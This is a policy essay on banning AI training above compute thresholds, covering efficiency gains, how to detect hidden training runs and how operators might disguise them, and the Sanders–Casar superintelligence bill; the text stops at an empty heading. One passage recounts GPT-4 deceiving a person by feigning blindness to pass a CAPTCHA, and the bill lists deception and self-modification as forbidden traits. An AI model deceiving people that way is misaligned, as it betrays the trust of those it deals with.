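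OpenAI's small reasoning models are another example. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, although OpenAI has not published the figures. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The three small models score 2.16, 2.29 and 2.47, so o4-mini is more than four-fifths of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would prohibit training GPT-4 again but would probably allow training o4-mini.

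These models show that efficiency has improved, but they don't determine g very precisely. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is so far ahead of GPT-4 that its compute is a poor guide to the minimum needed to equal GPT-4, so smaller models are a better check. MIRI's rate, a factor of 8.6 a year, implies that the minimum fell about 150-fold in 28 months, to around 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's line for the next level up, a score of 25, is based partly on a version of EXAONE 4.0 with only 1.2 billion weights.

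Such a small model is unlikely to match GPT-4 in general. It has far less room to store facts, and the index gives much weight to recent tests that nobody was training models for in 2023. Shah said he had no idea what was going on with that model. At g = 3, the minimum after 28 months would be about 1.5 × 10^24, ten times what MIRI's rate implies.

Direct comparisons between individual models also give different rates. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. The newer model was trained to reason at length before it answers, but the two were close in ability even without that extra training. OpenAI's GPT-3 and its much later gpt-oss-20b were trained with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI calculates from the difference in their scores on one test that efficiency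 improved by a factor of two to five a year. The low end of the estimates therefore has some support, but even g = 3 would have made a threshold from 2023 badly out of date by now.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer answers

Some methods developers have used to improve their models, such as distillation, add little or nothing to training compute. In ordinary training, the text shows a model only which word came next. In distillation, a stronger teacher model can also give the student model the probability of every other word that might have come next, or write out complete solutions to problems. The student learns more from each example, so it needs fewer.

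According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the larger model it learned from, with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training computation. Under a law that left BERT's training out of DistilBERT's total, this would count as a more than 30-fold reduction in computation.

Distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper, but it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the best teacher model. If every country had stopped at GPT-4, companies could have used distillation to make cheap copies of it but would have needed other methods to go further. Under a ban in one state, foreign companies can still improve their models, and local developers could keep distilling from those models if the foreign companies allowed it.

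Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason through a problem in steps. Epoch AI estimates that this improved the first reasoning models' results on difficult science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. On those tests, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could do about as well as an older kind of model trained with 9 × 10^25. Even if the law counted the computation used for reinforcement learning, it could be far less than the computation it replaced.

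A reasoning model can then use more computation each time it answers. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 100 times as much, and none of this computation counts as training. A million such answers would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The expense limits this somewhat. MIRI cites research in which language models produced working attack code for about $24 per success, and argues that an attacker would hardly notice such costs. Shah replied that cost does matter for the hardest tasks current models can do. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and supports a ban on large training runs, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model that became dangerous only after a great deal of reasoning might need a large cluster that the government was already monitoring.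 If it needed only a little reasoning, a government would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

### Access and performance

Supporters of compute thresholds have a reply to all this. Better methods are also available to the companies with the most computing, so the most capable models may still come from the largest training runs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computation:

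p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance a developer can get from them. Chips and methods both improve, so the performance a developer can get at any level of spending rises over time.

The paper describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. Training a program to identify the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget produces a better model. A company with a large budget can therefore stay ahead even as others reach its earlier level, and it is likely to be the first to encounter a new dangerous ability.

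In the basic model, budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and developers can use only AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each of these assumptions. Leading companies have strengthened their lead by raising their spending faster than others and increasingly keeping their methods secret. The lead weakens when model weights are released or stolen. It also shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company gains almost nothing by spending more on that task.

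Developments since 2023 broadly fit this account, because the leading companies have stayed a few months ahead of open-weight models. Training compute is a less reliable guide to which models lead, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok-3 and scored in the same range on MIRI's index, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a tenth of the compute. Seven months later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp outscored both with less than a hundredth of Grok-3's compute.

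A ban also weakens because developers who obey the compute limit keep improving their models. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise ability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale if training compute stayed constant. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points above GPT-4, so a developer held to GPT-4's compute would reach GPT-5's level in about three and a half years. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year, so on these figures a compute limit would have slowed progress by a little under half. The estimate of 0.3 is uncertain, and a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year would mean the developer takes between two and ten years.

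The distinction between access and performance is most useful for deciding which risks a frontier threshold can handle. In computer security, it matters who has the strongest models, because defenders can use them first. With biological weapons, one person with a good enough model might cause a disaster no matter how good everyone else's models are. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that biotechnology may favour the attacker, and say that overseeing the largest developers addresses the worst risks "at least for a time". The Campaign for AI Safety justified its ban by the danger of many people holding powerful models. The access effect increases that danger every year, and a stronger model at the frontier doesn't remove it.

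### Lowering or raising the number

A government that wants to supervise only the leading developers has to raise its compute threshold over time, or it will end up supervising hundreds of models, most of them far behind the best. Epoch AI draws this conclusion from its forecast. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that rises automatically because it is set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exclude GPT-4.

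The threshold in a ban on models more powerful than GPT-4 has to fall rather than rise, because the ban is meant to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, Kumar and Manning's threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP after four years. Even at g = 3, a ban would by then need a limit of about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, some 5,000 times lower, to stop anyone in the jurisdiction from matching GPT-4. A single number cannot serve both purposes, so a legislature has good reason not to copy a reporting law's threshold into a ban.

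Keeping the threshold fixed is simpler, but the law's purpose then gradually changes. A constant limit of 10^25 FLOP still slows local developers by denying them the largest training runs. However, it no longer prevents models more powerful than GPT-4, and it still blocks inefficient projects that would produce weaker ones. A legislature might reasonably accept this if it mainly wanted to delay the most advanced systems. It would then need to justify the limit by the risks of those systems, and GPT-4 would be only the historical reason for the figure.

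### Who adjusts the threshold

The quickest way to update the threshold is to let a minister change it by regulation. The minister could then respond within weeks to a sudden improvement in training methods. In New South Wales, either house of parliament can disallow a regulation, which gives legislators some control. But a developer might spend months preparing a lawful training run and then find that it had become a crime.

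The 2026 bill in Congress provides for annual revision, which lets developers plan, but methods improve between revisions. At g = 10, the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls tenfold in a year, so a limit that was right in January would be ten times too high by December. A regulator could instead set each year's limit at the level expected for the end of the year, but that limit would be stricter than necessary for most of the year.

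The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold as technology changes through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under a power granted by the original law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, then has three months to object and can extend that by another three. Kumar and Manning note that the EU can move its threshold in either direction. That much discretion would be risky for a ban, because a government under pressure from industry could raise the limit without a new vote on whether to keep the ban. A legislature could avoid this by delegating only the power to lower the limit.

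A statute could also lower the limit automatically, dividing it by a fixed factor g each year. Everyone would know the future limits in advance, but any error in g would compound. After four years, the limit with g = 10 would be more than 120 times lower than with g = 3, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either value.

Annual revision seems the best compromise for a criminal law, with a power to lower the limit faster in an emergency. Officials would need evidence for each change. They could look for the model, anywhere in the world, that matched GPT-4 with the least training compute, and set the limit below that amount. This would bring back the problems of test scores, and officials would learn of a more efficient method only after somebody had used it. The law would also need a rule for training runs already under way. If each run stayed subject to the limit in force when it began,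 developers would have a reason to start long runs just before every revision.

### What a lower limit costs

A lower limit affects many more developers. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus 94 more that probably belonged on the list. Epoch AI's forecasting study found at least 324 by May 2025, about ten times as many as it found above 10^25 FLOP.

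The extra models were also developed in different places. Few of the models above 10^25 FLOP came from outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes 45 of the models in its wider large-scale category to developers in the European Union and 41 to developers in the United Kingdom. In a country with no frontier developer, a ban at 10^25 FLOP might affect nobody at first, whereas one at 10^23 could stop universities and small companies from training models they can already afford.

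Most of those models would be much weaker than GPT-4. At g = 3, the limit after four years would be lower than the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3, so a law against surpassing GPT-4 would also ban repeating the training of a 2020 model. The limit must be that low to account for the most efficient methods anyone has. Pilz and colleagues observe that frontier companies increasingly keep such methods to themselves. A university that didn't know them might therefore reach the limit with a model much weaker than GPT-4.

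Enforcement becomes more expensive for the same reason. Inspectors looking for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP can concentrate on sites with thousands of chips. To find a run of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, they would also have to check clusters of 512 H100s, which could finish it in two weeks, or even 64, which would take 16 weeks. Barnett proposes putting all clusters above a certain size in monitored data centres. He accepts that governments would have to keep reducing that size as efficiency improved, or as developers learned to train one model across many small clusters. He thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

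The formula gives a rough idea of when this might happen for GPT-4's level of ability. One H100, which is far more powerful than an ordinary home computer, performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The compute needed to match GPT-4 would fall to that amount in 2031 at g = 3, in early 2028 at g = 6 and in early 2027 at g = 10. The earlier dates look doubtful because learning as many facts as GPT-4 knew presumably takes some minimum amount of computation, which the formula doesn't include.

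Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient training. One method he discusses is tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. He would prefer to limit this to research that increases general AI capabilities, but even then the ban would be far more intrusive than a limit on large data centres. A single state could question only the researchers within its borders, while those elsewhere could keep publishing better methods for anyone to use.

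## Detecting a prohibited training run

A ban deters developers only if they expect the authorities to notice a breach. The Campaign for AI Safety's three proposed instruments would show how much electricity a building draws (power surveillance), who is renting machines (know-your-customer, or KYC, checks) and how much computing they rent (reports from cloud providers). An investigator would have to infer from this information that somebody had trained a general-purpose model that exceeded the limit.

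### Electricity use

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and losses in the building raise this to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which could repeat GPT-4's training in 58 days, draws about 14 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 20,000 Australian homes. The power company would know about a connection of that size.

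Electricity use alone would not show whether a site was training a prohibited model. A single commercial data centre site in Sydney can supply more than 100 MW, and the largest AI sites in the United States draw several hundred, so a GPT-4-sized run drawing 14 MW could be one tenant's share of an ordinary data centre. Even a site that drew exactly 14 MW around the clock might be running a chatbot, mining cryptocurrency or rendering films.

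Electricity records are more useful for ruling sites out. A building that never draws more than 1 MW can run about 700 H100s, which would take 13 months to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. An authority could therefore ignore most buildings, though it would have to lower the power cut-off as new chips did more operations per watt.

### The rhythm of a training run

More frequent power measurements can help distinguish training from running a chatbot. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all compute for a fraction of a second and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. A chatbot's power use is much less regular because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing.

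Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an inspector could find the rhythm of training in a whole facility's power use with one meter. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so they borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a changing frequency. It detected at least 96% of five-minute samples that contained undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of samples from a site running inference. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Australia's wholesale electricity market uses five-minute readings, which are 600 times too coarse, so the state would need to install new meters rather than rely on existing records.

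The researchers then simulated eight ways for an operator to disguise the rhythm. Only varying the amount of work in each training step worked well, hiding up to 73% of samples. Over a full day, the detection technique still caught 87% of runs that used the strongest form of this disguise. In small experiments, two versions of the disguise needed 93% and 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

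The researchers simulated all the power data in this study because measurements of large facilities are proprietary, and they had not checked their model of inference against a real site. The technique also detects any regular cycle of the right speed, so some lawful work would trigger it. Under a compute-threshold ban, a site may also lawfully train smaller models. That training produces a rhythm too, and the rhythm doesn't reveal how large the run is.

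Sensors on individual chips are more precise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Using five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The best disguise they tried reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when a chip updates the weights raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

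Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. This has the advantage that inspectors don't have to guess in advance how someone might disguise training. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 had that rate, inspectors would face about 1,100 false alarms an hour. (One alarm is very thin evidence for a rate, so the real number could be quite different.)

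The method also needs clean reference recordings, and an operator could spoil them by training while the inspectors were recording. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm level hid a run completely. The monitor raised no alarm on declared work either, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong.

### How much computing a power reading can miss

Since training below the threshold stays legal, an inspector also needs to know how much computation took place. Every operation uses energy, so a site's total energy use should limit how many operations it could have run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how tight this limit is.

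The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A dishonest operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of the chip's capacity, the energy budget allows hidden work of up to

H = h × (r1 − r0) / c + s

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r1 and r0 are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and c is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The last term, s, allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws whatever it is doing. On Nvidia's A100, the researchers measured r1 as 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), r0 as 1.10 and c as 0.51, and s works out at about 0.26. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which makes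 the worst case a declared load of 42%. H is then 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16. In other words, the meter could not rule out hidden work greater than the chip's entire nominal capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work.)

That result assumes the cheat has every advantage at once, which may not be possible in practice. In a demonstration, hidden work equal to 41% of capacity passed the energy check. If 10,000 A100s could hide the same share, they would perform 10^25 hidden operations in about 90 days. The demonstration used simple low-precision arithmetic on single chips, not a real training run, so this estimate is only an illustration.

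An inspector could reduce the worst case to about 34% by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware, but would also need to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to measure independently. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work, the figure falls to about 6%. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly. An inspector could use the power surveillance proposed to New South Wales to decide which buildings to visit, but not to establish that anyone had exceeded a threshold.

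### What cloud providers can see

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many they rent and for how long, but it does not normally look at a customer's code, data or weights. Billing records alone are enough to rule out most customers. An H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, so a customer who rents fewer than about 2.8 million chip-hours cannot have performed 10^25 operations at that speed. With 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, the threshold is about 1.4 million chip-hours.

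A customer above that level may still be innocent, because running a popular chatbot can use just as many chip-hours. The provider could also check the readings that chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine of these readings, sampled once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall at identifying training, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the most difficult disguised workloads.

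It also flagged about 3% of other work as training. If one rental in a hundred involved hidden training, roughly three out of four flags would be false. A provider could reduce the errors by monitoring for longer or asking for an explanation, but it shouldn't report a customer to the police because of a single flag.

These readings are fairly trustworthy in a cloud, where the customer controls only the software it runs. A company that owns its chips could falsify them, and Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then require tamper-resistant hardware. KYC has a similar gap because a company that trains on its own chips is not a cloud provider's customer. The rule would catch a start-up that rents chips, but many of the largest developers have their own data centres.

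A customer could also divide a run among several providers, so that each saw only an amount of computing that looked harmless. The authority would have to combine all their reports and find out who really controlled each account, and it could do neither for providers it had no power over.

### KYC and reporting rules so far

The Campaign for AI Safety cited a Californian bill from September 2023, SB 294, that would have required commercial cloud providers to adopt know-your-customer (KYC) policies for large training runs. Its successor, the vetoed SB 1047, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model the bill covered. SB 53, which California enacted, has no KYC requirement.

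In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by those customers. In September, it proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or owned very large clusters. Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025.

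Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. It would have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and the place where the customer would use the product. American customers would have been exempt, so a domestic ban could not have relied on this rule. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

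S. 5616 would also have required the owner of a "covered data center" to report their name and the site's location, but not what the site was computing. The term covered sites with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. Such a site could perform the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 in about 56 hours at peak speed, or about six days at 40% utilisation.

The definition's threshold is much too high to enforce a ban at GPT-4's level. At the H100's usual 16-bit speed, a site would need 100,000 of these chips to qualify, drawing about 140 MW. A cluster of 10,000 would reach only a tenth of the threshold, and the 25,000 older chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 would also fall well below it. To find every site able to perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, the threshold would have to be about 30 times lower.

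The reporting duties now in force under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 fall on developers. Neither law requires data-centre owners or cloud providers to report a customer's training run. Relying on developers may be enough when honest ones have little reason to hide a run, but under a ban, a developer who reported a prohibited run would be admitting to an offence.

### Chip registers and location checks

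A government could track AI chips instead of looking for suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this approach because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to find. The government would record each chip when it left the factory or entered the country, and the owner would report every sale or move. Inspectors could count the chips on site and install cameras to show that none had left.

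A server could also check a chip's location remotely. It sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes three milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Anyone who extracted the key from the chip could defeat this check by answering from somewhere else.

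A timing check from Sydney would be precise enough to show whether a chip was in Australia, but often not whether it was in New South Wales. Canberra, which has its own data centres, is about 250 kilometres from Sydney, in a separate territory surrounded by the state. Chips there could pass the check even though a state ban might not apply to them.

A chip register is probably the cheapest way to give an authority a list of everyone able to break the law. It would be hard to compile for chips already sold, and a New South Wales register would depend on federal customs data or honest declarations by owners. A register also wouldn't show what the chips are being used for.

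### Inspections and training records

An inspector with a right of entry can ask about things that sensors can't detect. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the technical methods they review need years of development, but physical access can often take their place. They are mainly concerned with governments hiding violations from each other. A state enforcing its own law against a local company is in a stronger position because it can get a search warrant and demand documents.

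The most systematic form of audit is compute accounting, in which a data centre records what each chip did and when. Inspectors choose some of the recorded jobs at random, rerun parts of them on computers they trust, and check that the results match. The data centre must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

Inspectors who assume 60% utilisation, near the top of the usual range, would estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations, the owner would have to account for 79% of that computing. This seems achievable with good records, but rerunning the recorded work to check it is harder. The inspectors need a secure cluster of their own, and the owner has to trust them with code and data that its competitors would want.

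*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people rather than equipment: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and have many precedents, so a government could start one immediately. SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.

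How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the probability that someone would report it would be 87% with 100 people (1 − 0.98^100) and about 10% with five. Loyalties within a company are not independent, so these figures are rough, but whistleblowing seems to be a much better defence against a large laboratory than against a small team.

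### Runs spread over several sites

Most of these methods assume that a large run takes place in one building. In 2023 Google reported that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, which shows that a company with fast links between its sites can split a run of GPT-4's size. Training over ordinary internet connections has succeeded on a smaller scale. In 2024 the US company Prime Intellect released a model with ten billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/300 of GPT-4's estimated total, so it doesn't show that the same approach would work above 10^25 FLOP.

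Detection would be considerably harder if a developer split the training run among several sites. About 3,200 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. If they were divided among ten sites, each site would draw about 450 kilowatts, far too little to be covered by a rule aimed at huge data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government may therefore need to monitor even relatively small sites.

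Network traffic could reveal a distributed run, because the groups of chips involved have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full exchange at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes, which takes 27 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, whereas a page of chatbot output is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, fast enough for text answers but too slow for efficient distributed training. Developers could respond with methods that exchange data less often, so the limit would have to be strict, and it would inconvenience anyone with a lawful need to move a lot of data.

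The 2026 paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device on a data centre's link to the outside world that would record all traffic for later checking. The design is schematic and untested. Baker and colleagues also discuss taps on the connections between chips, which inspectors could use to check whether a cluster had run only the work its owner declared. They say it will probably remain possible to circumvent methods using chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

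### How detection changes with the threshold

The table shows the equipment needed to complete a run in 90 days, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation. The last column gives the share of computing that a hidden run of that size would need at a 10,000-chip site operating at 60% utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips | Power | Share of a 10,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | More than all of it |
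| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 21% |
| 10^24 | 320 | 450 kW | 2% |
| 10^23 | 32 | 45 kW | 0.2% |

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a large industrial site, and satellite photographs or planning records might be enough to find it. A run of 10^25 FLOP fits inside an ordinary commercial data centre, but it still uses thousands of chips and probably involves dozens of people. A run of 10^23 FLOP needs only four servers, which draw about as much power as one fast charger for electric cars. To rule out a hidden run of this size at a large site, an auditor would have to account for 99.8% of the site's computing.

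The proposed limit on network connections fails in the same way. A group of 128 H100s with no outside connection would need more than six years to reach 10^25 operations, but it could perform 4 × 10^23 in 90 days.

A ban becomes harder to enforce each time it lowers its threshold to keep up with better training methods. Baker and colleagues analyze only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which corresponds roughly to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP or higher, so their cautious optimism about verification doesn't apply to a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

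### Privacy and commercial costs

Monitoring would affect many people who were not training prohibited models. Hospitals, banks and film studios rent the same chips, and a know-your-customer scheme would give the state, or anyone who hacked it, a record of who bought computing power and how much. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Their suggested safeguards include limiting the rules to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

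A meter that takes two readings a second for a whole building reveals little about any one customer, but a fast probe on a single chip could be a serious risk. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models and even their weights. A badly protected monitoring system could therefore help someone steal a model, which is one of the dangers the ban is supposed to reduce.

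Supporters can reply that few firms own enough chips to be affected. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 3,200 H100s needed for a run of 10^25 floating-point operations in 90 days would cost $96 million. Only large companies, governments and a few research centres could buy that many, and they already deal with regulators on other matters. In New South Wales, a register of large owners, occasional inspections and a telephone line for whistleblowers might be enough.

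The reply is less convincing for renters. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting enough computing for 10^25 operations would cost $7 million, which implies about $70,000 for 10^23. Many university departments and small companies could afford that. Even buying the 32 chips needed for the smaller run would cost less than $1 million. An authority enforcing the lower threshold would have to collect records on thousands of customers, nearly all of whom would be doing nothing wrong.

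## Offences, penalties and the power to legislate

If inspectors find a training run above the limit, a court has to decide whether anyone committed a crime, so the statute must define the forbidden act, what the accused had to know, and who is responsible for a decision that hundreds of employees carried out. The New South Wales submission left nearly all of this undefined. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 specifies much more.

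### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The pause would affect the kind of systems companies already sell. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear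 rules.

After that, a licensing system would replace the pause. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes. A company with a charter could develop AI far more powerful than GPT-4, which the New South Wales proposal would never have allowed.

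The permanent ban covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar especially wanted to stop models from building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

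The ban on precursors could cover far more than superintelligence. GPT-4 deceived a person when it pretended to be blind to get help with a CAPTCHA, so on a literal reading even GPT-4 has one of the forbidden characteristics. Unless the bill sets a minimum level for each ability, this ban could prohibit more than the compute threshold does.

The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September defined superintelligence differently from the introduced bill. It also differed in giving no compute figure, so developers could not tell which models the pause would cover. It proposed up to 20 years in prison for anyone who violated or tried to circumvent the rules, and specified no mental state. According to press accounts, the introduced bill limits the prison terms to certain people who act recklessly.

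The bill sets no date for the end of the pause, so its length would depend on how quickly the government built the department. A president who disliked AI regulation could prolong the pause by not nominating a secretary. A similar delay left the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without a confirmed director for three years. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, and President Obama nominated Richard Cordray to run it in July 2011, but opponents in the Senate blocked his confirmation until July 2013. A delay that long would make the pause much like a standing ban, at least for companies that obeyed it.

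### Support, criticism and prospects

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Neither version of the bill had become law, according to The Standard's report on her statement. The House bill had gone to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

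Both versions will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The new majority removes one obstacle, but the Democratic leadership has not adopted the bill. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and he could veto the bill until January 2029. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

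Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including two whose statements the Los Angeles Times carried. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who gave his personal view, thought current development would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Some people inside the leading companies therefore want Congress to step in, but both men were talking about superintelligence, and neither gave a reason to stop training at 10^25 operations in particular.

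The sponsors also argue that companies should not choose their own limits. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. A statute would make such a promise enforceable, and no company would have to fear that keeping it would only help a rival in the same country.

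Some critics share many of the sponsors' concerns about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Others object that a pause would delay AI's benefits. A man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider, because AI-driven research might save his life. Casar said, in response to the general worry, that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Narrow medical models would mostly stay below 10^25 operations, but researchers who use a general-purpose model would have to wait for any improvement to it. Another objection, that a US pause would help China, concerns the effects of a ban on other countries.

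### The forbidden act

An offence of training above a compute threshold is awkward because a developer commits it only partway through a run. Under the House bill's definition, a system becomes an advanced AI system when its training reaches 10^25 operations, which takes about 29 days on a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. If a company planned a run of 2 × 10^25 operations on that cluster, the model would become unlawful halfway through.

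An inspector who found a training run before it passed the limit would want the power to stop it. California's SB 53 covers developers that have started training a model and intend to use more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach its threshold. A ban could likewise forbid anyone to begin a run that they plan to take past the limit.

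The ban also needs a rule about where an offence takes place. An engineer in Sydney can start a training run on rented chips in Oregon with one command, and the finished weights may never enter Australia. New South Wales criminal law already applies to offences committed partly in the state or that have an effect there, so a ban could cover the engineer, though the state may not want it to. A law that applied only where the chips are would miss local companies that rent computing abroad, but one that applied to everyone who took part could cover a researcher who joined a foreign project by video call.

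### Knowledge and recklessness

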